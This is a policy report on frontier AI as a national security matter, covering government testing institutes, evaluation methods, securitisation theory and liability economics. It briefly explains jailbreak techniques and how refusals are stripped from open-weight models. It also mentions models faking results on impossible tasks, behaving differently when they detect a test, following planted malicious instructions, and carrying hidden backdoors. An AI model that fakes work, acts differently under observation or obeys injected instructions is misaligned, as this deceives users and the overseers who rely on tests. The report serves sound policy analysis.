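# Frontier AI as a national security matter, and the government testing capacity this requires

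## Background: frontier models, how they are tested, and which public bodies are involved

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make them, and people use them to write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The models can also find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and they may help someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. Many officials, researchers and companies therefore now treat them as a national security matter. Others see AI mainly as a product that can deceive or injure its users, or as a source of unequal treatment, and would give oversight to different agencies with different powers.

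A government must check whether a security claim is true before acting on it, and a company's own announcement is weak evidence. Britain, the United States and other countries have therefore set up public bodies since November 2023 to test models themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries besides Britain with such a body, including France and Japan.

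### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights, first to improve the model's predictions of the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code, and then to improve its scores on tasks. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing hardware can run the model.

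A model that led the field in 2024 is unremarkable two years later, so a rule for frontier models has to define "frontier" by something measurable. The EU's AI Act uses computing power, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, uses ability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classified benchmarking process under the order determines whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". Computing power is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack. Measuring that ability, which is closer to what a security agency cares about, requires someone to test the model.

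Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. A user types a request into an app, or a program sends one over the internet, and only the answer comes back. The company can therefore read requests, block an account, change the model or switch it off for everyone.

Other developers, including several leading Chinese ones, publish the weights for anyone to download. These models are open-weight but often not open source, because their training data and code stay private. People can run an open-weight model on their own machines and retrain it as they like. Its developer cannot see what they do with it or recall the copies.

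How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute, Britain's testing body, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer figure holds, a government that restricts a closed model because of its hacking ability has perhaps half a year before anyone can download something comparable. The comparison covers only cyber tasks, and the lag in biology or chemistry could well be different.

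### Safeguards, jailbreaks and dual use

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and companies usually combine several. Companies train the model to refuse certain requests. Separate filters, often smaller AI models, scan the model's inputs and outputs and can halt a conversation. Account checks limit who may use the most sensitive abilities, and staff or automated monitors look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

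A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model past these safeguards. In simple cases, a user presents a harmful request as fiction or as an exercise for a security course, or splits it into steps that each look innocent. Programs find other jailbreaks by trying thousands of variations until one works. Companies worry most about a "universal" jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests, because one person can find it and share it with everyone else. Users of open-weight models hardly need a jailbreak, because they can run the model without the company's servers, where the filters and account checks run, and can remove the refusals with a modest amount of retraining.

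Safeguards are harder to design in computer security because harmful skills are mostly inseparable from useful ones. For example, a program might reserve room for 64 characters of a user's name but never check how long the name is. A model that reads the code and notices the missing check has found a vulnerability. The program's maintainer needs that finding to add the check, while an intruder needs both the finding and an exploit. Here, the exploit would be an overlong name whose extra characters spill into neighbouring memory and make the computer run the intruder's commands. The exploit also has a defensive use, since maintainers often want a working demonstration before they treat a flaw as urgent.

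Dual-use technology has both peaceful and hostile applications. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reads Executive Order 14409 as placing advanced AI in this class, alongside the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement. About forty states use this agreement to coordinate their export controls.

In the autumn of 2026, the British government used frontier AI to defend its own systems and suffered an attack that may have involved AI. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 12 October 2026) reported that two pilots using frontier AI on government systems had helped officials find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. Seven weeks later, after an attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that its speed and nature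 suggested the attackers had used AI tools. His statement, published in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), was an inference from the pattern of the attack, made before investigators had finished their work.

Dual use also limits what filters can achieve, because a filter that blocked every request to look for vulnerabilities would block defenders too. Companies therefore consider who is asking as well as what they ask for, and some give security professionals access to capabilities that they withhold from the public.

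### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. The testers choose a set of tasks, give the model instructions and tools, and score the results by a rule they fixed in advance. They run the model many times because it may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. In a common kind of cyber evaluation, they hide a string of characters on an isolated computer network and give the model a command line. The model passes if it returns the string, which it can do only by breaking in. If the tasks and scoring stay the same from model to model, so that scores are comparable, the test is a benchmark. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI made with the US government's testing centre to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry.

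One kind of test, the capability test, measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. They give it good tools, clear prompts, plenty of time and a lot of computing power, a process called elicitation. They also prefer a version of the model without its safeguards, because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers set it up badly, so a capability score is best read as a minimum.

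Propensity is what a model tends to do when nobody is steering it towards a particular result. To measure it, testers build situations that resemble ordinary use and count how often a given behaviour appears. For example, they might give the model a programming task it cannot complete honestly and record how often it fakes the result. The weak point is realism, because models can sometimes tell a test from real work, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

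Testers check a model's safeguards by acting as attackers. They take the version the public will use, try to get help that it should refuse to give, and record whether they succeed and how much effort it takes. The results go out of date quickly because the company may change its filters or someone may publish a new jailbreak.

A single model can look safe on one of these measures and dangerous on another. For example, a model might be able to write a working exploit and never do so unasked, but provide one to anyone who claims to be a student. An official worried about criminals would find the capability and weak safeguards alarming and the good propensity irrelevant. The propensity result would matter most to an official worried about a model causing damage on its own.

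AISI tests in all these ways. Its work covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on two years of testing. AISI tests models before and after release. Pre-deployment access gives a company time to fix what the testers find. Later tests catch changes in the safeguards and new tools that people attach to the model.

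### The public bodies

Six bodies come up again and again in the debate about who should oversee frontier AI.

- The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and studies how to reduce their risks.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, is AISI's American counterpart.
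- The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.
- The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to defend theirs.
- The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer-protection law, including the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.
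- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

The two specialist testing institutes have the weakest legal position of the six. AISI cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST obtained access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI through agreements that did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish test results. The FTC and the AI Office have statutory powers. The FTC can demand documents from a company and take it to court. The AI Office can require information and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules.

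NSA and CISA contribute knowledge of real attackers and the systems they target. Both belong to a taskforce on national security testing, chaired by CAISI, that had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Its subjects, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, include nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities.

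The newer American testing programme is narrower. It measures the hacking ability of the most advanced US models, and companies take part voluntarily (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). NSA has a key role in it. Its deputy director would not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The White House finalised the framework for the tests in August 2026 but did not release it to the public (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

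The White House has also become more directly involved in AI. In October 2026 Trump created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The name follows a late September executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI's official name changed to match and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By early November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

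AISI's communication with the top of government is more public. At the end of November, its directors wrote to Burnham that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read this passage to a parliamentary committee, and The Straits Times printed it in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

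### Chronology

- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and founds its AI Safety Institute; the United States announces one of its own.
- November 2024: The two institutes publish a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first in the AI Security Institute's record of its work.
- February and June 2025: The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute, and the American one becomes CAISI.
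- April 2026: Anthropic gives its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because of its hacking ability.
- June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, and the Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.
- August 2026: The White House finalises its voluntary tests of models' hacking ability.
- September to October 2026: The White House asks companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies have reviewed them; Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.
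- December 2026: AISI and CAISI still depend on companies' consent for access to new models, and AISI is preparing proposals for international standards ahead of a G20 meeting in Miami.

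## What it means to call frontier AI a national security matter

Officials who frame frontier AI as a national security matter take a position on whom it threatens, who should act, with what powers and on what evidence. They usually do not spell these positions out.

People who call frontier AI a national security matter mean that the models endanger the state, critical infrastructure or the population as a whole, and not only their users. The danger comes from hostile governments, terrorists and criminals who get hold of a capable model, and in some accounts from a model that its operators can no longer control. Intelligence, defence and cyber agencies should therefore take part in the response, along with the ministers they answer to, and they may use powers that most regulators lack, such as export controls.

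Officials also ask the public to accept more secrecy and less proof than usual. Executive Order 14409 has a classified threshold for covered frontier models, while few people would accept a secret safety threshold for household appliances. Most lawsuits start after an injury, but a security agency is supposed to prevent even the first successful attack on the power grid, so it acts on a forecast, a test result or an intelligence report, and it may refuse to show the evidence.

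In practice, most cases can be classified by asking whether the harm would reach the country as a whole and whether ordinary agencies could deal with it using their ordinary powers.

### Securitisation theory

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional state measures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains it by comparing terrorism with road accidents. Road accidents kill far more people each year, but governments suspended civil rights and built large surveillance programmes in response to terrorism. The idea of securitisation comes from a group of scholars in Copenhagen. In *Security* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde treated security as a particular type of politics, whereas earlier writers had treated it as a fact about the world.

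In their account, an actor with authority, usually a government, declares that something with a legitimate claim to survive faces an existential threat. The thing under threat may be a state, an economy, a national identity or an ecosystem. The declaration is a speech act, like a promise or the naming of a ship, because saying the words is itself an action. It is only a "securitising move" until an audience accepts it, and success is "not decided by the securitizer but by the audience", which may be the public, a parliament or a military elite. If the audience agrees, the actor can break rules that would otherwise bind it. Until then, the issue belongs to normal politics, where governments argue over it, pass laws and set budgets.

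E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* uses France in November 2015 to illustrate the whole sequence. After the Paris attacks, President François Hollande declared that France was at war, called the destruction of Islamic State a necessity, and ordered border controls and a state of emergency. Scholars who apply the theory here study how the government turned the attacks into a war, without doubting that the attacks happened. Similarly, one need not decide how dangerous AI is before asking whether governments have securitised it.

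Wæver prefers "desecuritisation", the return of an issue to normal politics, because he distrusts what states do when rules no longer constrain them. Some critics reply that certain dangers deserve emergency treatment, and they usually cite climate change.

Scholars also disagree about what counts as a successful securitisation. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, found conflicting passages in the 1998 book. One makes emergency action and rule-breaking part of the definition, while in another Buzan and his co-authors "do not push the demand so high" and ask only that someone argue for the existential threat. Floyd added that democracies seldom suspend the law and instead make exceptions by passing new laws, granting emergency powers, or applying their existing security apparatus to a problem it has not handled before. Her own test requires neither an audience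 nor an existential threat. Someone must identify a threat that justifies a response, the relevant agency must change what it does, and the person who identified the threat must use it to justify the change.

### How well AI fits the theory

Of the many claims that AI threatens national security, few concern survival. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, came close in February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he spoke of people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". Most official statements are drier and discuss risks, capabilities and vulnerabilities. The AISI directors' warning to Burnham in late 2026 went further, since it concerned human control over AI itself, but they hedged it.

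It is less clear that an audience has accepted the claim. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, start from the premise that the United States, the EU and China have all securitised AI, but their data give some reason to doubt this for the United States. They recorded which terms appeared together within a span of fifteen words in official policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, the best-connected term was "risk", and "right" and "privacy" were also among the top five. The terms most closely tied to "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability", which are engineering terms. In the Chinese texts, the best-connected term was *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and the term most closely tied to it was "stability". The European texts centred on product certification. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same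 vocabulary for different things. However, their American texts include President Joe Biden's 2023 AI order, and the collection stops before the events of 2026, so the findings may be a poor guide to current US policy.

People may accept that frontier AI is a national security matter partly because they have little direct experience of its dangers. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on when commercial AI becomes a strategic matter, predicts that people accept a threat more readily when they lack such experience, and more readily still when great powers are rivals. Many people have used a chatbot, but very few have watched a model break into a network. They usually have to trust a company or a testing body about the risks of hacking and biological weapons. E-IR calls companies functional actors, meaning that they can shape how people see a threat but cannot move an issue outside normal politics.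 Anthropic made the danger more believable when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but only a government could make the restriction compulsory.

From 2023 to 2025, the American and British governments kept to ordinary politics by founding institutes, signing voluntary agreements and publishing test results. Exceptional measures did not come until June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The department needed no new law, so the order resembles the case Floyd describes in which a state uses an existing security apparatus to deal with a new problem.

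Whether a country has securitised frontier AI therefore depends on the definition. If securitisation requires exceptional measures, the United States did it in June 2026 at the earliest, and Britain has not done it, since AISI still cannot compel a company to share a model. By Floyd's test, Britain did it in February 2025, when Kyle named a threat and set up a new team to deal with it.

Olaf Corry's concept of "riskification" may describe Britain better. It covers permanent programmes that make a country less vulnerable, with no external enemy to defeat and no suspension of the rules. An institute that tests models year after year looks a lot like such a programme. Floyd rejects the concept because it overrides how officials see their own work, and British officials do call their work security.

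### The model as hazard and the model as asset

Two people can agree that AI is a national security matter and want opposite policies. Under the hazard framing, the model itself is the danger, so the state should check it before it spreads. Under the race framing, the model is a strategic asset in a contest with China, and each check causes a delay that helps China.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described the view of frontier AI as a security hazard, as it stood in September 2024. Governments feared that coming models would help malicious actors make cyber-weapons and perhaps biological weapons, so they wanted developers to report the largest training runs and independent testers to examine the results. Belfield proposed that regulators could one day also approve risky training runs in advance and use independent tests to decide whether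 a company may release a model. An international agency modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, would monitor the national regulators, and countries outside the scheme would lose access to the most advanced chips.

By early 2025 the race version had become prominent in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces it through speeches and company submissions. Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation argued that the United States would lose the race without it. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May, but it never became law.

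Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and judges it by its own goal, national security. He argues that it depends on three assumptions, all of them false:

- **A lead lasts.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.
- **Regulation slows innovation.** Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to produce the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD.
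- **Speed without safeguards makes a country safer.** Abiri expects the reverse: more cyber breaches and machine-made disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons later, and in the end AI systems that nobody can control.

Abiri's case against a lasting lead is the strongest part of his argument. It is consistent with AISI's finding that open models, including Chinese ones, are only months behind on cyber tasks. His case on innovation is weaker because, as he acknowledges, much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. Carmakers had years to adapt to emission limits, so the lesson may not apply to software that companies replace every few months.

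In the same Paris speech, Vance said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. People who hold the race version reply that if these regimes will do this whatever America does, restraint at home removes little of the danger and weakens the country best placed to respond. A short lead can even be a reason to move faster. A three-month review would use up half of a six-month lead, and American defenders would spend those three months without a tool that their attackers will soon have.

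This reply is a good argument against a slow licensing system but a much weaker one against a two-week test. The disagreement is partly about China, but much of it is about how long a check takes and whether the company can keep working during it.

### How the two institutes were renamed

Kyle announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. The name was meant to reflect a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not cover bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would assess frontier AI with the Ministry of Defence's scientists.

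Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

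Some critics thought the new focus too narrow. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compared worrying only about misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the aeroplane. Kyle's letter partly answers this, since he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain could not afford to ignore them. AI Now, an American research group critical of the industry, raised a different worry in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. It saw a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the models' cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

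Kyle promised that UK AISI's work "won't change", and this has mostly held true. In 2024, Belfield expected government evaluations to cover dual-use capabilities, effects on society, the safety and security of the systems, and loss of control. The institute still studies all of these, including how reliably models behave as intended and how people can control models that do not. Its list of priority risks also includes the manipulation of people and the effects of AI on economic and social structures. In the spring of 2026 it published cyber tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, at about the same time, a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The institute also gained a team dedicated to crime, and the government openly ruled out only bias and freedom of speech as subjects.

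The American change came on 3 June 2025, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave a single institute, CAISI, work that served both the hazard version and the race version. The hazard work would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". For the race version, CAISI would assess "adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition, guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help to secure American dominance of international standards.

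Unlike Kyle, Lutnick did not name a research subject that would be dropped. He complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Carvao (2025) found this language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick also promised that AI systems would remain secure to national security standards. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

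MacKenzie was right that the tests of dangerous capabilities and the voluntary agreements with companies would stay. The centre also took on the explicit task of comparing American AI with its rivals. In autumn 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average twelve times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from the user's task. CAISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini matched DeepSeek's best model at 35% lower cost.

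Anyone who builds a product on DeepSeek needs to know about the hijacking results, but the price comparison is market research. Lutnick presented the whole evaluation as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, and a secretary of commerce has an obvious interest in American models coming out ahead. CAISI has continued this work, and NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and an assessment of GLM-5.2 in 2026.

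The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its name. Belfield called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, but NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### Hard cases

A model that can write working exploits fits the definition best. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated multi-step cyber-attacks from start to finish. In a real attack, hackers working for a foreign state could target hospitals or water companies, and a consumer agency could do little to stop them or protect their targets. Such a model is a national security matter whether officials see it as a hazard or an asset, but the two views lead to different advice. An official who sees a hazard would hold the model back while maintainers fix their software, and one who sees an asset would get it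 to American defenders quickly. If a model finds only well-known flaws, a company's own security staff can deal with them.

Mass scams are harder to classify. Kyle put fraud in AISI's remit, but his government described that remit as "national security and crime", which suggests that it saw the two as separate. Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks did not include fraud. A scam run by AI may rob a million people, but the losses fall on individual accounts, and the police, banks and consumer agencies already have powers to deal with it. It is better to call this crime, unless a hostile state runs the campaign or the losses are large enough to shake trust in the payment system.

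Chatbot harm to teenagers falls outside the definition. The harm comes from a product that a company offers to the public, with no enemy involved, and bodies such as the FTC can pursue the company under consumer-protection law. Secrecy would make matters worse, because parents need to know which products are dangerous. UK AISI nevertheless funds research on emotional dependence on AI companions, so a testing institute can study a harm without treating it as a national security threat.

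Dependence on a foreign supplier is the hardest case, because a country can be exposed for years without any attack. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned of risks to "application developers, consumers and U.S. national security". Which of these applies depends on who uses the model and how. It is a national security problem if a defence ministry or a power company cannot work without the model, but a consumer matter at most if a student uses it for homework. Through its app, DeepSeek holds users' data and controls their access. Running downloaded weights avoids this, but the developer may have trained a hidden behaviour into them, which is why Lutnick told CAISI to look for backdoors.

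Depending on a foreign supplier can be a security problem even when the supplier is not an adversary. Britain depends largely on American companies for frontier models, and in the autumn of 2026 a request from the White House was enough to interrupt AISI's access to new models.

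## The argument that dangerous capability calls for state oversight

The case for state oversight of the most capable models rests on four premises:

1. Some models give their users serious offensive capability, or soon will.
2. Much of the harm falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it.
3. The state has knowledge and powers that companies lack, such as classified threat intelligence, criminal law and command of the country's defences.
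4. Checking a model before release, or soon after, reduces the harm at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises hold, the state should oversee such models. Oversight can range from a duty to report accidents to a power to forbid a release, and people who accept the premises still disagree about how much oversight they justify.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt development or deployment when a system shows worrying abilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a similar position in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026), writing that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if outside testing shows that it poses unacceptable risks.

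Anthropic previously focused on milder measures, mainly transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might well have missed the worst of them. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April 2026, removed that doubt.

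Anthropic set out the details in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The proposed rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure the EU uses, and only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. They would cover four risks: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with each violation. Amodei also wants protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

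Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The revenue threshold exempts small companies, which weakens the first accusation but does not remove it, because a rival that grows past the threshold would have to build testing and security programmes that Anthropic already runs.

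### Whether the models give much offensive help

In early 2025, supporters of oversight had to argue from trends. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, conceded that the models then in use probably did not threaten national security. But OpenAI's ratings of its own leading models for cyber and weapons risk had risen from low to medium in about seven months. By June 2026, supporters could cite an existing model, Mythos Preview, which according to Anthropic had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

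A sceptic can accept all this and still ask about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools. A model that writes competent exploits gives little uplift to a skilled hacker who already writes them, or to a novice who can download equally good ones.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a tester jailbroke Fable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had turned up a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the same jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

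The two sides had nearly swapped positions since the spring. *Leviathan Waking*, an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, reports that Anthropic was warning about Mythos at that time, while Sacks suggested that the company had a "boy who cried wolf" problem. Anthropic's two claims are compatible, since a narrow jailbreak exposes only part of what a model can do. Still, the episode shows how easily people adjust their estimates of uplift to suit the decision they want.

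If five models can find the same flaws, that is a good reason not to restrict only one of them, but it strengthens the case for a rule that covers all five. The objection that human experts and older tools can also find these flaws is harder to answer, and the answer depends mostly on price and volume. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that software can run in any number of copies, and estimates that a capability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within a year. A model no more capable than a good hacker is still dangerous if thousands of less skilled people can rent it.

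Defenders gain from the models too. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from earlier writers that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, so theory alone is unlikely to settle which side it favours. A software company has the advantage of being able to search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, but a hospital may run the old version for years after the company has fixed them. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a memo on what the White House should do about frontier AI, expect defenders to adapt more slowly than attackers unless the government keeps helping them. If they are right, a government can partly determine the balance between attack and defence, for instance by deciding who gets a new model first.

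Biology is less favourable to defenders. A model that helps someone make a dangerous virus may also help scientists design a vaccine, but they need months to test and manufacture it, and the disease can spread in the meantime.

### Why the developer's incentives are too weak

In an invented example, releasing a model would earn a firm $2 billion but carry a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $4 billion, twice what the firm would earn. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would not release the model. But this firm has only $50 billion in assets, and no court can collect more than that. It therefore expects to pay 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion. That leaves an expected profit of $1 billion, so it releases the model.

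The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk. It counts only the firm's earnings as a benefit of release and leaves out what customers gain.

| Chance of disaster | Expected damage | What the firm expects to pay | Net result for everyone | Net result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1 billion | $0.25 billion | +$1 billion | +$1.75 billion |
| 2% | $4 billion | $1 billion | −$2 billion | +$1 billion |
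| 5% | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | −$8 billion | −$0.5 billion |

When the chance of damage is between 1% and 4%, the expected damage exceeds the $2 billion gain, but the firm still makes money.

Limited assets also discourage precautions. Suppose the firm could spend $0.8 billion on safeguards that cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5%. Expected damage would fall by $3 billion, and the release would become worthwhile for society as a whole. But the firm's expected bill would fall by only $0.75 billion, slightly less than the safeguards cost, so it would release the model without them.

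Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when it could not pay what a court might order. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell made this problem part of a general theory of when to rely on lawsuits and when to rely on rules. He argued that the choice depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

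Two of these count against relying on lawsuits for frontier AI. The worst harms could exceed any developer's assets, and victims of a cyber-attack may never learn which model the attackers used. If the victims had only an even chance of tracing the attack and winning, the firm in the example would expect to pay $0.5 billion. But Shavell's earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), showed that regulation also fails to reduce risk by the right amount, because the regulator knows too little about the risk.

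Companies have reasons besides legal liability to be careful. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview when no law required it, and a developer whose model took down a power grid would lose customers as well as face lawsuits. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces reinforce liability in product accidents but provide too little discipline when a catastrophe harms people who aren't customers. The patients of a hacked hospital, for example, never chose the model and cannot switch to a safer one. Trout also describes AI developers as racing for market share, which penalises any developer that stops to take precautions.

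Insurance might correct the firm's incentives. If the law made the firm in the example insure against the whole $200 billion, a fair premium would be $4 billion, and the firm would have to reduce the risk or give up the release. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a mandate of this kind, limited to catastrophic risks and ideally served by one specialised insurer that the developers jointly own. The insurer would have its own reasons to inspect them. It would also need to be able to pay $200 billion, or the problem of limited assets would move from the developer to the insurer.

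Ball disputes the idea behind all these calculations, that a developer should pay when a customer misuses its model. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company, he argues, and nobody sues the electricity company over a crime committed with a computer. He imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything anyone ever does with that intelligence. He also objects that plaintiffs go after the richest defendant, who may not be the one most at fault, and that only about half the money courts award reaches victims.

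This is a reasonable objection to lawsuits, but it does not show that developers have the right incentives. Ball writes that any sound system must make them bear these costs "to at least some meaningful extent", and he notes that many of the industries the law protects from such suits are very heavily regulated. Lawsuits also come too late to prevent the worst cases. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) favours a large role for liability but still concludes that regulation is needed alongside it, because tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, acts only after the harm.

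### What the state can add

A company can notice that an account on its own servers is asking about power station control systems, but it cannot know that a foreign intelligence service controls the account, or that the same group broke into a utility last month. Intelligence agencies sometimes do know. Rosen and Covino want the office of the director of national intelligence to combine classified reports about attackers with what CAISI learns from developers and outside testers, and to pass the result to the agencies that defend networks. They also want the NSA to help developers detect attempts to steal their models, because they think most frontier companies are vulnerable to the best state and criminal hackers.

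The state can also do things that would be illegal or impossible for a company, such as arresting an attacker. Ortega gives the examples of coordinating electricity companies after an attack on the grid, and of speeding up vaccine production and ordering social distancing after the release of an engineered disease.

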